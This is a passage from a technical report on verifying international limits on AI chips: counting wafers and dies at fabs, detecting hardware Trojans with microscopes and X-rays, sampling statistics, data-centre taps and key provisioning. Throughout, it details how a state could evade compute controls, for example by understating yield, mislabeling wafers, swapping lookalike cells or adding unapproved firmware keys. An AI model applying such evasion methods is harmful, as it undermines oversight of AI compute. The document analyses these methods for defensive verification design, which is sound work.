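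The INF precedent fits worst on size. A missile needs a large truck, but 100 wafers contain about 13 kilograms of silicon and fit in four carriers. Once cut, the 6,300 H100-sized dies on those wafers would weigh about 9 kilograms, and one person could carry them out in a backpack. Inspectors would therefore have to check people, parcels, waste bins and empty chemical drums as well as large vehicles.

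A fab could make this manageable by sending all its wafers out through one or two doors, where inspectors would open, count and reseal every carrier. X-ray machines at the other exits would scan for silicon. Baker also proposes that gate inspectors check for chipmaking machines and construction materials coming in. That is much closer to looking for missiles, because an EUV machine is about the size of a bus and arrives in many crates.

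The gates would be harder to control where several fabs share a site or a packaging line is next door. Inspectors would then have to draw their boundary around the whole complex or monitor the passages between buildings.

### Checking the building and its purchases

To find hidden machines, inspectors need to know what should be in each room. The IAEA collects the plans of nuclear plants and visits to confirm that the plants match them, a procedure called design information verification. In a fab, inspectors could measure rooms and follow the pipes and cables. A hidden lithography machine would need power, cooling water and very clean air, and the lines that supply them are harder to conceal than a door.

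Wasil and colleagues give concealed manufacturing capacity as the way to evade fab inspections. Fabs change all the time, and the owner of a plant that replaces machines every month could easily explain away a wall that isn't on the plans. The owner might also hide one machine rather than a whole production line. If lithography limits the fab's output, a single extra lithography machine could raise it while the other equipment ran for longer.

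Inspectors could check a fab's declared production against evidence from its suppliers. A few companies, led by Shin-Etsu and SUMCO of Japan, make most of the world's blank wafers. If their sales to a fab exceeded its declared wafer starts, inspectors could ask where the extra wafers had gone. They could do the same with the light-sensitive coatings used in lithography or the gases used in etching.

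This method detects large discrepancies better than small ones. A fab could stockpile wafers before the agreement took effect, get them from a sister plant that makes ordinary chips, or polish used test wafers and print on them again. Chemical use varies with the product and the recipe. A state with its own wafer suppliers could falsify both the suppliers' records and the fab's. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* lists silicon wafers among the materials that governments could restrict, but nearly all chips are made from them, so tight restrictions would affect the whole industry.

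### Readiness and reliability

Scher and Thiergart rate the feasibility of physically inspecting and continuously monitoring fabs as "High", meaning that they know of no major technical obstacle, and expect setup to take less than a year. The rating covers inspectors, cameras, staff interviews and inventory audits. They rate the tracking of raw materials and parts as "Medium", with one to three years of preparation, partly because it is unclear whether any raw materials are specific enough to AI chips to be worth tracking.

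These ratings assume political will similar to that behind the American response to the attacks of 11 September 2001. Scher and Thiergart call their assumptions very optimistic and have low confidence in most of the estimates. A year seems plausible for cameras, gate checks and stocktakes, which use existing equipment, but short for a sensor that both the fab's owner and a rival state would trust.

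Baker tentatively considers the whole scheme highly reliable. It has at least five layers of defence against a state trying to obtain and use many undeclared chips, though some of the layers work at data centres rather than fabs. Baker judges that some combinations of layers, including one with sensors on the machines, could have at least a 90 percent chance of detecting each attempted violation. Baker bases this estimate on how similar methods have performed, because there are no trials in fabs to draw on.

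Several layers are better than one only if the same trick doesn't defeat them all. Suppose that three layers each have a 30 percent chance of missing a violation. If they fail independently, the chance that all three miss it is:

0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 2.7%

But if all three checks rely on the fab's own production log, one good forgery could defeat them all, and the chance of a miss would stay close to 30 percent. A verifier would do better to combine the log with a count at the fab's gate and a supplier's sales records than to add two more checks on the log.

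### A month's output, die by die

A material balance shows how accurate all this would have to be. The number of whole dies on a round wafer is approximately:

dies per wafer ≈ πd² ÷ 4S − πd ÷ √(2S)

Here d is the wafer's diameter and S is the area of one die. The first term divides the wafer's area by S, and the second subtracts the dies that the edge cuts off. For a 300-millimetre wafer and an 814-square-millimetre die, the formula gives 86.8 − 23.4, or about 63 whole dies.

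The formula is accurate enough for planning but not for an inspection. The actual number of dies per wafer depends on the shape of the die, the gaps between dies and the unusable rim of the wafer. An error of one die per wafer would put the monthly total off by 10,000 dies, so inspectors should take the exact number from the lithography machine's exposure pattern.

Suppose a fab finishes 10,000 of these wafers a month, carrying 630,000 dies in total. I chose this volume because it is easy to scale, not as an estimate for any real plant. Suppose also that 51 percent of the dies work but the fab reports 50 percent.

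| | Actual | Reported |
|---|---|---|
| Dies on finished wafers | 630,000 | 630,000 |
| Working dies | 321,300 | 315,000 |
| Rejected dies | 308,700 | 315,000 |
| Working dies missing from the records | 6,300 | 0 |

The fab has accurately declared its machines, wafer starts and finished wafers, but it has understated its yield by one percentage point. This hides 6,300 working dies a month, as many as there are on 100 whole wafers.

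An outsider would find it hard to spot the lie. Companies keep their yields secret because they show what a chip costs to make and how well a process is going. Yields on large dies are also very sensitive to small changes in the process. In the simplest model, a die works only if it has no defects, and the yield is:

yield = e^(−A × D)

A is the die's area in square centimetres and D is the average number of defects per square centimetre. For an H100-sized die, the yield would be 44 percent with 0.10 defects per square centimetre and 48 percent with 0.09. A cleaner machine alone might cause that small change in defects, which would raise the yield by almost four percentage points, or nearly 24,000 dies a month.

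Inspectors can use statistics to detect a fab that starts understating its yield more easily than one that has always done so. The fab's 10,000 wafers would fill 400 carriers. If yields varied independently from carrier to carrier, with a standard deviation of five percentage points, the monthly average would have a standard error of 5 ÷ √400 = 0.25 points. A one-point drop would therefore stand out if the process were stable. But if the fab had understated its yield from the first day, the inspectors would have no accurate figures for comparison.

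### Scrap, test wafers and partly defective dies

A better approach is to count every die, whether it works or not. The fab in this example would then have to show inspectors 315,000 rejected dies but would have only 308,700. The inspectors could see that 6,300 were missing without knowing the true yield.

The fab might respond by hiding good dies in the reject pile and retrieving them later. If it did, 2 percent of the dies in the pile would work, and inspectors who retested 150 random rejects would have about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one. One working die wouldn't prove cheating, because factory tests sometimes reject good dies by mistake, but a larger sample could show whether the number of working dies was suspiciously high.

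Storing the rejects securely until they are destroyed would take little room, since a month's worth would contain less than half a tonne of silicon. Baker suggests that inspectors and cameras watch the destruction of scrapped chips and machines, or that owners store them until they are too old to matter. The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would treat broken and defective AI chips as working ones until its inspectorate certified their destruction. A fab mandate could apply the same rule to dies.

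The rule makes sense because many rejected dies could still do useful work. The H100's die has 144 processing blocks, but the fastest version that Nvidia sells needs only 132 and a slower version only 114. A die with only 100 good blocks would fail both standards, yet it might still do about three-quarters of the fastest version's work. A company has little use for such a chip, but a state that wanted a secret cluster might want it. Even an honestly reported yield would therefore understate the number of dies that a violator could use.

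A fab could also hide wafers before they are cut into chips. Fabs run test wafers to check their machines, and some of these go through many of the same steps as product wafers. If a fab reported using 2,000 test wafers a month, it could hide 100 product wafers by mislabeling them as test wafers, and they would make up only 5 percent of the reported total. It could also falsely report product wafers as broken. Inspectors could ask to see used test wafers and weigh the pieces of broken wafers, although a fab that polishes and reuses its test wafers might have few to show.

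Much of the counting by die would happen outside the fab. Wafers often leave the fab whole, with a digital map of which dies passed the test, and the packaging house cuts them up. The fab's output can then be counted in whole wafers, and the problem of yield arises at the packaging house instead. If both plants were inspected, the wafers leaving the fab should match those arriving at the packaging house. If only the fab were inspected, inspectors could account for every wafer and still lose track of 6,300 dies a month.

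### From missing dies to a hidden cluster

Whether 6,300 missing dies a month matters depends on how many chips a violator needs. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) defines large-scale use as thousands of AI chips running for several months. By that standard, one month's missing dies could be enough. Barnett's 2026 estimate for training a frontier model was higher, at 10,000 or 100,000 chips.

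The table shows how long a one-point misstatement would take to supply clusters of different sizes. An H100 contains one large compute die, and a Blackwell contains two.

| Cluster | Significance | One die per chip | Two dies per chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 chips | Largest cluster the draft treaty would leave unmonitored | 2 hours | 4 hours |
| 1,000 chips | The draft's commentary is unsure whether inspectors could find it | 5 days | 10 days |
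| 10,000 chips | Barnett's lower figure, and near the limit for satellite detection | 7 weeks | 14 weeks |
| 100,000 chips | Barnett's higher figure | 16 months | 32 months |

The draft treaty and the satellite estimate use H100s as their unit. A Blackwell chip has more than twice an H100's computing power, so the table's two columns would be much closer if they listed computing power instead of the number of chips.

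A 100,000-chip cluster would take a long time to build from this source alone. It would also be hard to hide, since Scher and Thiergart estimate that 100,000 H100s would draw about 130 megawatts. Medium-sized clusters are more troubling because the fab could supply one in less than two months and satellites might miss it. If the fab told a bigger lie and understated its yield by five percentage points, it would hide 31,500 dies a month and could fill the 100,000-chip cluster in just over three months.

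The violator would still have to turn the dies into usable chips. If the dies were for Blackwells, 6,300 of them would make 3,150 chips, which would need 25,200 stacks of high-bandwidth memory and space on an advanced packaging line. A hidden supply of dies is much less useful if inspectors also count memory and packaging. But a state that made its own memory could falsify those accounts too.

The example fab makes about 7.6 million dies a year, so to be sure that it hid fewer than 10,000, inspectors would have to account for all but 0.13 percent. The margin for any one fab would have to be smaller still. Baker points out that small errors at each stage can add up to a serious violation, so each stage needs a stricter limit than the system as a whole. A reported yield that nobody outside the company can check to within a percentage point is not nearly accurate enough.

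Clerical mistakes or software that loses track of carriers could cause an imbalance, so an imbalance would not by itself prove that a fab had cheated. Under the draft treaty, production must halt at any plant where inspectors can't track it adequately, which gives the owner a strong reason to keep good records. But stopping a leading-edge fab over 100 missing wafers would cost far more than the wafers are worth, so governments would probably hesitate to do it. An agreement could set out smaller steps to take first, such as a full recount, more inspectors, or a temporary ban on shipments of the affected product.

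Inspectors have to keep counting after the wafers leave the fab. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes random audits of a chip register, with inspections from fabs to data centres, and argues that not every chip would need auditing because a frontier data centre needs so many. That is reasonable for a cluster of 100,000 chips but less so for one of 1,000. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) suggests tracing a random sample of exported chips through contracts, shipping documents and delivery records. It warns that following every sale isn't feasible, because chips pass through server builders, distributors and resellers in several countries. The journey from the fab to the packaging house is much simpler, usually involving two companies and sealed carriers of identical wafers. Inspectors could therefore check every shipment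 there and use random sampling only for later sales.

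## Testing finished chips for the required mechanism

Inspectors need to test finished chips as well as count every die that leaves a fab, because a count doesn't show whether the dies match the approved design. Tests that leave the chip working are quick but can miss a well-hidden change, while tests that show individual transistors are slow and usually destroy the chip.

### Running the chip

The simplest test is to withhold a licence and see whether the chip stops working. Inspectors could run this test on every chip, and it would expose a fab that had left out the licence check.

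But functional tests like this rarely set off a well-hidden Trojan, as Behnam found in *Validation of Hardware Security and Trust* (2018), a survey of detection methods. Suppose that a hidden switch turns off the licence check when the chip receives one particular 64-bit number. Trying a billion numbers a second, a tester could need as long as:

2⁶⁴ ÷ 10⁹ = 1.8 × 10¹⁰ seconds, or about 585 years

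Testers can improve their odds by choosing inputs more carefully. In one method from Behnam's survey, they look for signals inside the chip that rarely change, then generate inputs that make each one change several times. These inputs are more likely to set off a trigger connected to those signals. The trigger could still fire without any visible effect, so later researchers also searched for inputs that carry the effect to the chip's outputs.

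Many chips can also test themselves. A built-in circuit feeds inputs to the logic, compresses the responses into a short signature and compares it with the expected one. Different responses can produce the same signature, so an attacker can design a Trojan that leaves the signature unchanged, according to *Two Countermeasures Against Hardware Trojans Exploiting Non-Zero Aliasing Probability of BIST* (2015). A dishonest fab could also alter any circuit a designer adds to detect tampering. An inspector would do better to supply the inputs and read the full responses on trusted equipment.

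### Power measurements and trusted samples

An added circuit draws some current and may slow the signals it is connected to. An inspector can look for these effects by comparing a chip's power use and timing with those of a trusted sample, often called a golden chip. In principle, this could reveal a Trojan that nobody has triggered.

A Trojan can be tiny. One with 1,000 transistors would add only one transistor for every 80 million in an Nvidia H100. Two Trojan-free chips from the same wafer can easily differ in power use by a much larger fraction. Exercising one part of the chip at a time would make the Trojan's effect easier to see, but the inspector would need to know which part to exercise.

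A trusted sample is also hard to obtain. *EVHA* (2022), which presents an image-based inspection system, notes that common detection methods need a reference model. Inspectors could take chips from the production line, dismantle some to confirm they match the approved design, and use the others as references. But they would have to assume that the intact chips were the same as the ones they destroyed.

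Comparing chips with each other can't reveal a change the fab made to the masks, because the reference chip will contain the same change. Inspectors can't get a reference from another manufacturer, because no second company makes Nvidia's leading-edge dies, and a copy made on a different process would have different power use and timing anyway. To find such a change, they have to compare the chip with the approved layout.

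### Comparing microscope images with the layout

Any change in a chip's logic must also change its physical structure, as *Rapid mapping of digital integrated circuit logic gates via multi-spectral backside imaging* (2016) points out. An inspector who could see the whole structure could look for a Trojan without having to guess what triggers it.

In *Red Team vs. Blue Team*, a 2023 security conference paper, Puschner, Moos and colleagues tried this on four real chips from successive process generations. A "red team" secretly edited the chips' layout files, so each chip differed from its file as if a fab had tampered with the chip. A "blue team" then had to find the differences.

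The edits involved standard cells, the ready-made groups of transistors from which designers build most of a chip's logic. There were ten edits per chip, in random places. In four of them, the chip had a logic cell where the file showed only filler, and in the other six, it had a different logic cell from the one in the file.

The blue team milled and etched away the silicon from the back of each chip to expose the lowest layer, then photographed it with a scanning electron microscope. Software matched the images to the layout and compared cells that were supposed to be the same type. It also checked for vias, small vertical connections that show up as bright dots, where the layout showed only filler.

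| Process generation | Logic and filler cells | Area | Changes found | False alarms | Microscope time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 453,850 | 2.1 mm² | 10 of 10 | 136 | 34 hours |
| 65 nm | 571,060 | 1.8 mm² | 10 of 10 | 6 | 23 hours |
| 40 nm | 917,819 | 1.1 mm² | 10 of 10 | 15 | 53 hours |
| 28 nm | 1,467,851 | 1.0 mm² | 7 of 10 | 360 | 36 hours |

The team found 37 of the 40 changes, with 517 false alarms among 3.4 million cells. Dust or debris caused 161 of the false alarms. All three missed changes were replaced cells on the 28-nanometre chip.

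Those misses could have come from poor images or from cells that really look alike. To find out which, Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the same images in *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*. They combined 50 pictures of each cell type to remove noise, recorded where its vias were, and checked whether each cell on the chip fitted its label better than any other type.

This method found all 24 replaced cells, including the three the earlier team missed. False alarms for replaced cells fell from 136 to 30 on the 90-nanometre chip and from 343 to 91 on the 28-nanometre chip, but rose from 11 to 16 on the 40-nanometre chip. On the 65-nanometre chip they rose from 6 to more than 5,000, because the software mistook bright specks in the images for vias. Dorschel and colleagues suggest using both methods together, since they tend to fail for different reasons.

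However, three of the four chips used a cell library in which some cells have different functions but identical via patterns. The 28-nanometre library had five such pairs. A sharper microscope of the same kind wouldn't reliably distinguish them. The red team had chosen its replacements at random, whereas a real attacker would pick cells that look alike. Dorschel and colleagues showed in a design study that a few such swaps could disable the access controls of a small processor, though they never made the altered chip.

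Designers can avoid this weakness by leaving out the lookalike cells. Doing so in a 28-nanometre design increased its area by only 0.013 percent and its power use by 0.022 percent. A verifier could require this before approving a design. It would matter even more on newer processes if cells become harder to tell apart as they shrink, as Dorschel and colleagues expect. They base this prediction on only one library at 28 nanometres and none at the leading edge.

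Functional tests and microscope images also make up for some of each other's weaknesses. A chip that can pass the licence test and still evade the check usually needs a hidden trigger, and adding one changes more cells, which leaves more to find in the microscope images.

Images of the lowest layer don't include the wiring above it, so they wouldn't show a licence check that someone had disconnected by changing only the wires. To see the wires, the inspector would have to strip the wiring layers one at a time or use X-rays. An attacker could also alter the dopants, the impurities that give each part of a transistor its electrical properties, without changing the transistor's shape. Some electron-microscope techniques can show dopants, but Dorschel and colleagues expect that imaging a whole die this way would be expensive and difficult.

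### X-ray images

X-rays pass through a chip's wiring, so researchers can image all its layers without removing any. Ptychography produces the sharpest images. Researchers move the sample through an X-ray beam in tiny steps, so that the illuminated spots overlap, and record the pattern of scattered rays at each step. Software reconstructs an image from these patterns. Repeating the process from many angles gives a three-dimensional image.

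In 2024, researchers at the Paul Scherrer Institute, a Swiss national laboratory, imaged part of a commercial 7-nanometre chip at a resolution of 4 nanometres. Their previous record, from 2017, was 15 nanometres. The improvement came largely from replacing long exposures with bursts of short ones, which let software correct for a slight wobble in the beam.

The technique is non-destructive, but preparing the sample meant cutting out a piece less than 5 micrometres across, about a twentieth of the width of a hair, according to the Paul Scherrer Institute's *New X-ray world record*. Physics Today's *Imaging advance enables 3D maps of the smallest microchips* (2024) reports that collecting the data took 40 hours. An upgrade to the synchrotron, the particle accelerator that produces the X-rays, could in theory reduce this to an hour.

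In an earlier experiment, the institute also imaged a flat sample of a 16-nanometre chip without cutting out such a small piece, and achieved a resolution of 18.9 nanometres. This is closer to what an inspector would need, though it doesn't show the finest details of a current AI chip.

In *High-resolution, Data-driven 3D X-ray Imaging of Microchips using Ptychography* (2025), Aidukas, Phillips and colleagues wrote that X-ray methods were still too slow for inspecting chips on a large scale. They proposed taking fewer measurements by using the regular, layered structure that lithography gives a chip.

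Two experiments in 2026 extended the technique, but neither tested it on a leading-edge chip. *Sub-8-nm resolution AKB-mirror-based hard X-ray ptychography via generalized Wirtinger projections* (2026) reports a resolution below 8 nanometres at China's High Energy Photon Source, but on a gold test pattern. Work at a second site matters for a treaty because each state would prefer to examine samples on equipment it controls. *BeST* (2026) reports a test of a new image-reconstruction method on a 40-nanometre microcontroller at a synchrotron in Hamburg. The chip first had to be thinned from the back.

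An inspectorate could use a laboratory machine instead of a synchrotron. *Using a 4-megapixel hybrid photon counting detector* (Fonseca, Levine and colleagues, 2026) describes a modified electron microscope at NIST that produces X-rays internally. It imaged about 1,200 cubic micrometres of a 130-nanometre chip in just over 10 hours, compared with roughly 240 hours using the previous detector. The resolution was 75 to 80 nanometres, sharper than the 300 nanometres to 1 micrometre typical of commercial X-ray tools. At that resolution, the microscope might show some of the thicker wires in an AI chip, but not its transistors.

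### From a square millimetre to a whole AI chip

None of these teams examined a complete AI processor. The H100's die, at 814 square millimetres, is almost 850 times the size of the 28-nanometre chip in the table. At the same speed, photographing it with one microscope would take:

36 hours × 814 ÷ 0.962 = about 30,500 hours, or 3.5 years

The H100's smaller features also require finer images. Halving the width of each pixel would quadruple the number of pixels, raising the imaging time to about 14 years. A laboratory could cut the die into pieces and share them among dozens of microscopes, but that would be a major project for a single die. Analysts would also have to check about 77,000 suspicious cells, assuming the better of the false-alarm rates for 28-nanometre chips, which was 91 per chip. At a minute per cell, this would take one person roughly eight months.

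X-rays at 4-nanometre resolution would take far longer. *High-performance 4-nm-resolution X-ray tomography using burst ptychography*, the paper behind the 2024 record, reports a speed of 14,000 resolution elements, or tiny blocks of the image, per second. If each block is a cube 4 nanometres wide and the H100's circuits and wiring are 5 micrometres thick:

814 mm² × 5 µm ÷ (4 nm)³ = 6.4 × 10¹⁶ blocks

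6.4 × 10¹⁶ ÷ 14,000 per second = about 144,000 years

The synchrotron upgrade might make the scan 40 times faster, but it would still take 3,600 years. The thickness is an assumption, though no realistic value would make the scan practical.

Inspectors could instead concentrate on the mechanism. Petrie's proposed off-switch has 10,000 security blocks of about 40,000 transistors each. At the H100's average density, one block would cover about 400 square micrometres. An X-ray scan of it would take about 26 days at the 2024 speed and perhaps 16 hours after the upgrade. All 10,000 blocks would cover about 4 square millimetres, which an electron microscope could photograph in roughly a week at the 28-nanometre speed, or several weeks with finer pixels.

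This would show whether the blocks were intact, but not whether a wire elsewhere on the chip bypassed them. Inspectors could use infrared light to check the rest of the die more coarsely. Silicon is partly transparent to infrared, and Huang (2023) used infrared to inspect chips still mounted on their circuit boards (*Infra-Red, In-Situ (IRIS) Inspection of Silicon*). Inspectors would probably have to take the cooler off an AI chip first.

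Huang's infrared imaging method shows features about a micrometre across, and one square micrometre of an H100 holds nearly 100 transistors. The method could therefore reveal a missing security block or a large unexpected circuit, but not a swapped cell. Huang proposes combining it with the chip's self-tests. The image would rule out extra circuits large enough to fake the test results, and the self-tests would check details too small for the image to show. Requiring a chip to pass both would make it harder to fake, although both could still miss a small trigger.

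### How many chips to test

Inspectors can't put every chip under a microscope, so they need to know how large a random sample to take. Suppose a fab has made N chips, M of which lack a working mechanism. Each chip picked at random has a probability of 1 − M/N of being compliant. The chance that all n chips in the sample are compliant is therefore (1 − M/N)ⁿ. To have a probability p of finding at least one bad chip, the inspectors need:

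n = ln(1 − p) ÷ ln(1 − M/N)

With one million chips, 10,000 of them bad, and a 90 percent chance of detection:

n = ln(0.1) ÷ ln(0.99) = about 230

The formula assumes that the test always detects a bad chip. If it detects only a fraction s of them, M/N becomes s × M/N. A test that detects half of the bad chips therefore needs a sample about twice as large.

| Bad chips in one million | Sample size, perfect test | Sample size, test that catches half |
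|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 230 | 460 |
| 1,000 | 2,300 | 4,600 |
| 100 | 23,000 | 46,000 |

The required sample size depends on the share of chips that are bad and hardly at all on the total number of chips. Finding at least one of 100 bad chips among 10,000 takes about the same sample size as finding at least one of 10,000 among a million. A cheat can therefore hide more bad chips in a larger shipment at the same risk of being caught.

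If a test takes minutes, does no damage and can detect the violation, inspectors might as well run it on every chip instead of a sample of 230. Sampling matters mainly for destructive tests. Photographing one square millimetre on each of 230 dies would take nearly a year on one microscope at the 28-nanometre speed, or about five weeks on ten. Photographing all 230 dies in full would take more than 800 microscope-years.

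Regular inspections can work with smaller samples. Cankaya points out in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* that a state trying to cheat secretly fails if inspectors catch it even once. It has reason not to try if the chance of detection multiplied by the harm it would suffer if caught exceeds what it expects to gain. If 1 percent of a fab's output is bad, testing 69 chips a month gives a 50 percent chance of catching it in the first month, rising to 94 percent after four months at that rate.

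False alarms limit how much a single result can prove. A test that wrongly flags 1 percent of good chips will flag two or three in a sample of 230 even when the fab is honest. The sample would contain about as many bad chips if 1 percent of the fab's chips really were bad. Inspectors would therefore need to retest every flagged chip with a slower, more reliable method before accusing anyone.

Inspectors must also choose the chips themselves and spread the sample over the whole period of production. If they took all 230 from one wafer carrier, they could find every chip correct even if the fab had cheated on other whole batches. Sampling depends on an accurate count, since inspectors can't sample chips that are missing from the fab's records.

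### When every chip has the same flaw

A flaw in the approved design, or in a mask that the fab uses for every wafer, will be in every chip, so random sampling is the wrong model for it. Even a sample of one will contain the flaw, and whether inspectors find it depends on how closely they look rather than how many chips they test.

A test that catches half of the bad chips may miss the rest because of random noise, in which case testing a larger sample helps. But if it misses them because it can't distinguish two kinds of cell, it will miss the same swap in every chip. A sample-size calculation that assumes random misses would then give inspectors false confidence.

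To find flaws shared by chips from the same mask set, inspectors should study a few dies from each set as thoroughly as they can, and start again when the fab changes a mask. They can then use faster tests on a larger random sample to check that other chips match the ones they studied. The close study would also provide a better trusted sample, since inspectors would have compared other dies from the same mask set with the approved layout. But a fraction of the chips could still have a change too subtle for the faster tests to detect.

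Mask records help inspectors decide which approach to use. Evidence of an unregistered mask would make a mixture of good and bad chips more plausible, so inspectors would need a larger sample.

### Monitoring data centres instead

Cankaya, who works at MIRI, thinks rival states should not rely on inspecting chips at all, and that the verifier should instead attach its own monitoring devices to the computers in a data centre. His working draft argues that researchers should largely stop trying to make AI chips that both sides can trust. Arms-control specialists have spent three decades trying to build electronic equipment that two nuclear rivals would both trust, and by his account they have succeeded only with extremely simple chips.

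Devices called network taps would copy the traffic entering and leaving a group of AI servers, compute hashes of it, and send only the hashes to the verifier. The data-centre owner would keep the original data or a way to reproduce it. Later, the verifier could pick some hashes at random and require the owner to put the matching data into a secure room inside the data centre. Each side's computers would rerun the work there and check whether it broke the rules. The computers would release a result only if their findings matched.

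Neither side would have to trust the other's processors. The owner would receive a copy of everything the verifier's taps sent out and could recompute the hashes to check that they contained no secrets. The parts that both sides had to inspect would be much simpler, such as optical splitters, which consist of two fused glass fibres and are far easier to check with a microscope than processors are.

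Taps would also work with chips already sold. Cankaya wants a system that uses existing components, takes weeks or months to deploy, and costs less than 10 percent of what the monitored hardware costs, ideally less than 1 percent. These are design requirements, not results from a working installation. Rerunning AI work exactly can be difficult, and a mismatch might come from a software fault rather than cheating.

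A state that can design a Trojan with a rare trigger and lookalike cells has a good chance of getting it past any test that inspectors could run on a full-size AI chip today. This is a strong argument against making silicon inspection the only safeguard in a treaty between rivals.

The reply is that taps can monitor only the data centres that have them. They also need guards, cameras and control over who touches the equipment, to stop someone from running a cable around them. If a chip disappears from a truck or a warehouse, its built-in licence check goes with it, whereas a tap stays in the data centre. Scher and Thiergart see a similar advantage in location reporting, which could work without giving inspectors access to the site and might reveal only a chip's approximate location. They note that location reporting depends on the fab making the mechanism correctly and on the chip resisting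 tampering.

A domestic regulator may not need protection against a state-designed Trojan. If the likely offence is leaving out the licence check to win a forbidden sale, functionally testing every chip and closely inspecting a few dies could be enough. This would cost much less than guarding taps in every data centre that uses the chips.

Rivals would have more reason to pay for both taps and built-in mechanisms. Taps could monitor the declared data centres, where most of the chips should be, and limit the damage if the chips contained an undetected Trojan. Built-in mechanisms would then matter most for chips that went missing. A state planning to divert chips would have to insert a Trojan before they left the fab and then get the chips past the inspectors' count.

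## Confirming that the mechanism is switched on and stays with the chip

Even when a chip matches the approved design, someone still has to activate it by writing in its keys and locking its test functions, usually after the wafer has left the fab. The verifier then has to make sure that the chip reaches its registered buyer in that state and that no later update reverses these steps.

### Activating a chip

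Nvidia says it fuses a private signing key into each Blackwell chip during manufacture and never exposes the key to software, firmware or the host computer. It doesn't appear to publish the full procedure. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, a 2026 security analysis, calls Nvidia's confidential-computing system proprietary, highly complex and difficult to inspect. But the published procedures for Caliptra and OpenTitan, which are open-source roots of trust, show the usual steps.

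CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra Subsystem Provisioning Guide* describes the process for Caliptra. Much of it involves fuses, which are memory bits that can change from 0 to 1 but never back. The chip starts with every fuse at 0. A tester, the machine that connects to the chip's contacts, sends a password that unlocks the test functions. The tester then checks the circuits and writes further passwords into the fuses. After that, moving the chip from testing to manufacturing, or from manufacturing to normal use, requires the right password.

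The tester next moves the chip into its manufacturing state and writes the remaining fuses. These include a 512-bit secret unique to the chip and hashes of the public keys that the chip will use to check firmware signatures. The chip uses the secret to create a key pair, keeps the private key, and sends out the public key with a request for a certificate, which is a signed statement that the key belongs to a genuine chip. A hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device that holds the signing key, checks the request and signs the certificate.

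Finally, the tester moves the chip into its production state, which closes ordinary test and debug access. The chip can't return to an earlier state, because the fuses record each change.

CHIPS Alliance describes all this as happening at the final test after packaging, but lets companies choose the stage. OpenTitan's *Device Provisioning* splits the work between wafer test and the packaging house. The wafer tester gives each die an identifier and passwords, and can lock it for shipping. The packaging house unlocks the chip, tests it again, gives it keys and a certificate, and loads its first firmware. According to OpenTitan's *Device Life Cycle*, the hardware blocks anyone from loading certain root secrets while the test functions are enabled.

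| Step | Usual place | What an inspector could check |
|---|---|---|
| Write the identifier and passwords | Wafer test, at the fab or a contractor | Every die has its own identifier |
| Create or load the secret key | Packaging house | The key-loading equipment and its logs |
| Sign the certificate | Packaging house, under the chip designer's authority | Each certificate belongs to a real chip |
| Record which firmware keys the chip accepts | Packaging house | No unapproved key is on the list |
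| Close test and debug access | Packaging house | The state that the chip reports |
| Sign the firmware | Chip designer | The signed version matches the approved one |
| Install the firmware | Packaging house, server builder or data centre | A live attestation |

An inspector who stayed at the fab might see the identifiers being put into the chips but would miss nearly everything else. For example, the designer signs the firmware in an office that the chips never pass through.

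Closing debug access isn't always final, either. Companies need a way to investigate faulty chips, so Caliptra has room for eight public keys that control debugging in the production state. Anyone with a matching private key can reopen some debug functions. A separate state for chips that customers return opens them almost completely. A verifier would want to know who holds the keys and passwords, and might require its own signature before anyone could use them.

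### Who could hold a copy of the key

Anyone with a copy of a chip's private key can impersonate the chip. For example, a laptop with the key could answer location checks from an approved data centre while the real chip ran somewhere else. The risk depends partly on where the key came from.

One option is for a device at the packaging house to generate the key and load it. In OpenTitan's version, the chip creates a temporary key pair, and the device encrypts the loaded key so that only this chip can read it. The tester between them handles only encrypted data. This protects the key from factory staff, but the device had it in readable form, so whoever runs the device could have kept a copy.

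The chip can also generate its own key pair from electrical noise and send out only the public key. Nobody has to handle the private key, though a copy could still exist if someone rigged the random number generator or if the factory software secretly sent the key out.

With this method, the signing device also needs proof that it is connected to a real chip. Otherwise it might certify a key that someone had made on a laptop. OpenTitan uses a secret shared by the chip and the signing device, but this protection depends on the foundry and the packaging house not working together to defeat it. That assumption is reasonable for two separate companies, but under a treaty the same government might control both.

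A third source is manufacturing variation. When some kinds of memory power up, each cell tends to settle at 0 or 1 because of small accidental differences between its transistors. The chip reads a block of these cells, corrects any that have changed since last time, and turns the pattern into a key. Engineers call this a physical unclonable function. The factory can't choose the key, and the chip doesn't store it while the power is off. But anyone who could read the pattern during setup could keep a copy. Ansari lists the technique as a possible way to identify chips in a register, and notes that its security and feasibility need more research.

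| Source of the key | Who could hold a copy | What the inspector should watch |
|---|---|---|
| Loaded from outside | Whoever runs the key-generating device or its backups | The device, its software and its backups |
| Generated on the chip | Whoever rigged the random number generator or the factory software | The generator's design and the software used during activation |
| Manufacturing variation | Whoever read the pattern during setup | Test access during setup |

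Generating the key on the chip seems the best choice for a treaty, because the verifier has to review the chip's design anyway and there is no outside store of private keys to guard. A public key fixed in the masks isn't a substitute, because the chip needs its own private key to prove its identity.

### Inspecting the activation line

Inspectors would start with the signing device. They could check its seals, compare its software with the approved version, and confirm that it is on an isolated network, as CHIPS Alliance recommends. The device's log should then record the identifier of every chip it certifies.

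Suppose a packaging house assembles 10,000 chips, ships 9,600 and rejects 400. The log shows certificates for 9,750 different identifiers. The extra 150 should belong to rejected chips that failed a test after they were certified. If inspectors examine the rejects and find only 120 with certificates, then 30 certificates belong to no known chip. Chips may have left the plant without being recorded, or someone may have certified keys for chips that never existed. Counting signatures instead of identifiers wouldn't be enough, because the device may sign twice for the same chip if the connection fails.

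Even when the numbers match, the verifier should cancel the certificates of rejected chips and have the plant erase their keys. Caliptra has a "scrap" state for this, which permanently clears the secrets in the fuses. But clearing the root of trust doesn't necessarily stop the rest of the processor. If an AI chip still ran without its keys, scrapping it would be an easy way to free it from the licence check. Inspectors could test this by scrapping a few good chips and trying to run them.

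Inspectors should also read the fuse settings that aren't secret. Caliptra has 16 slots for the hashes of the manufacturer's firmware keys, and an extra hash in an unused slot could let someone sign firmware that lacks the governance mechanism. Another fuse turns off the protection against installing old firmware. A chip with either setting wrong could still pass a functional test.

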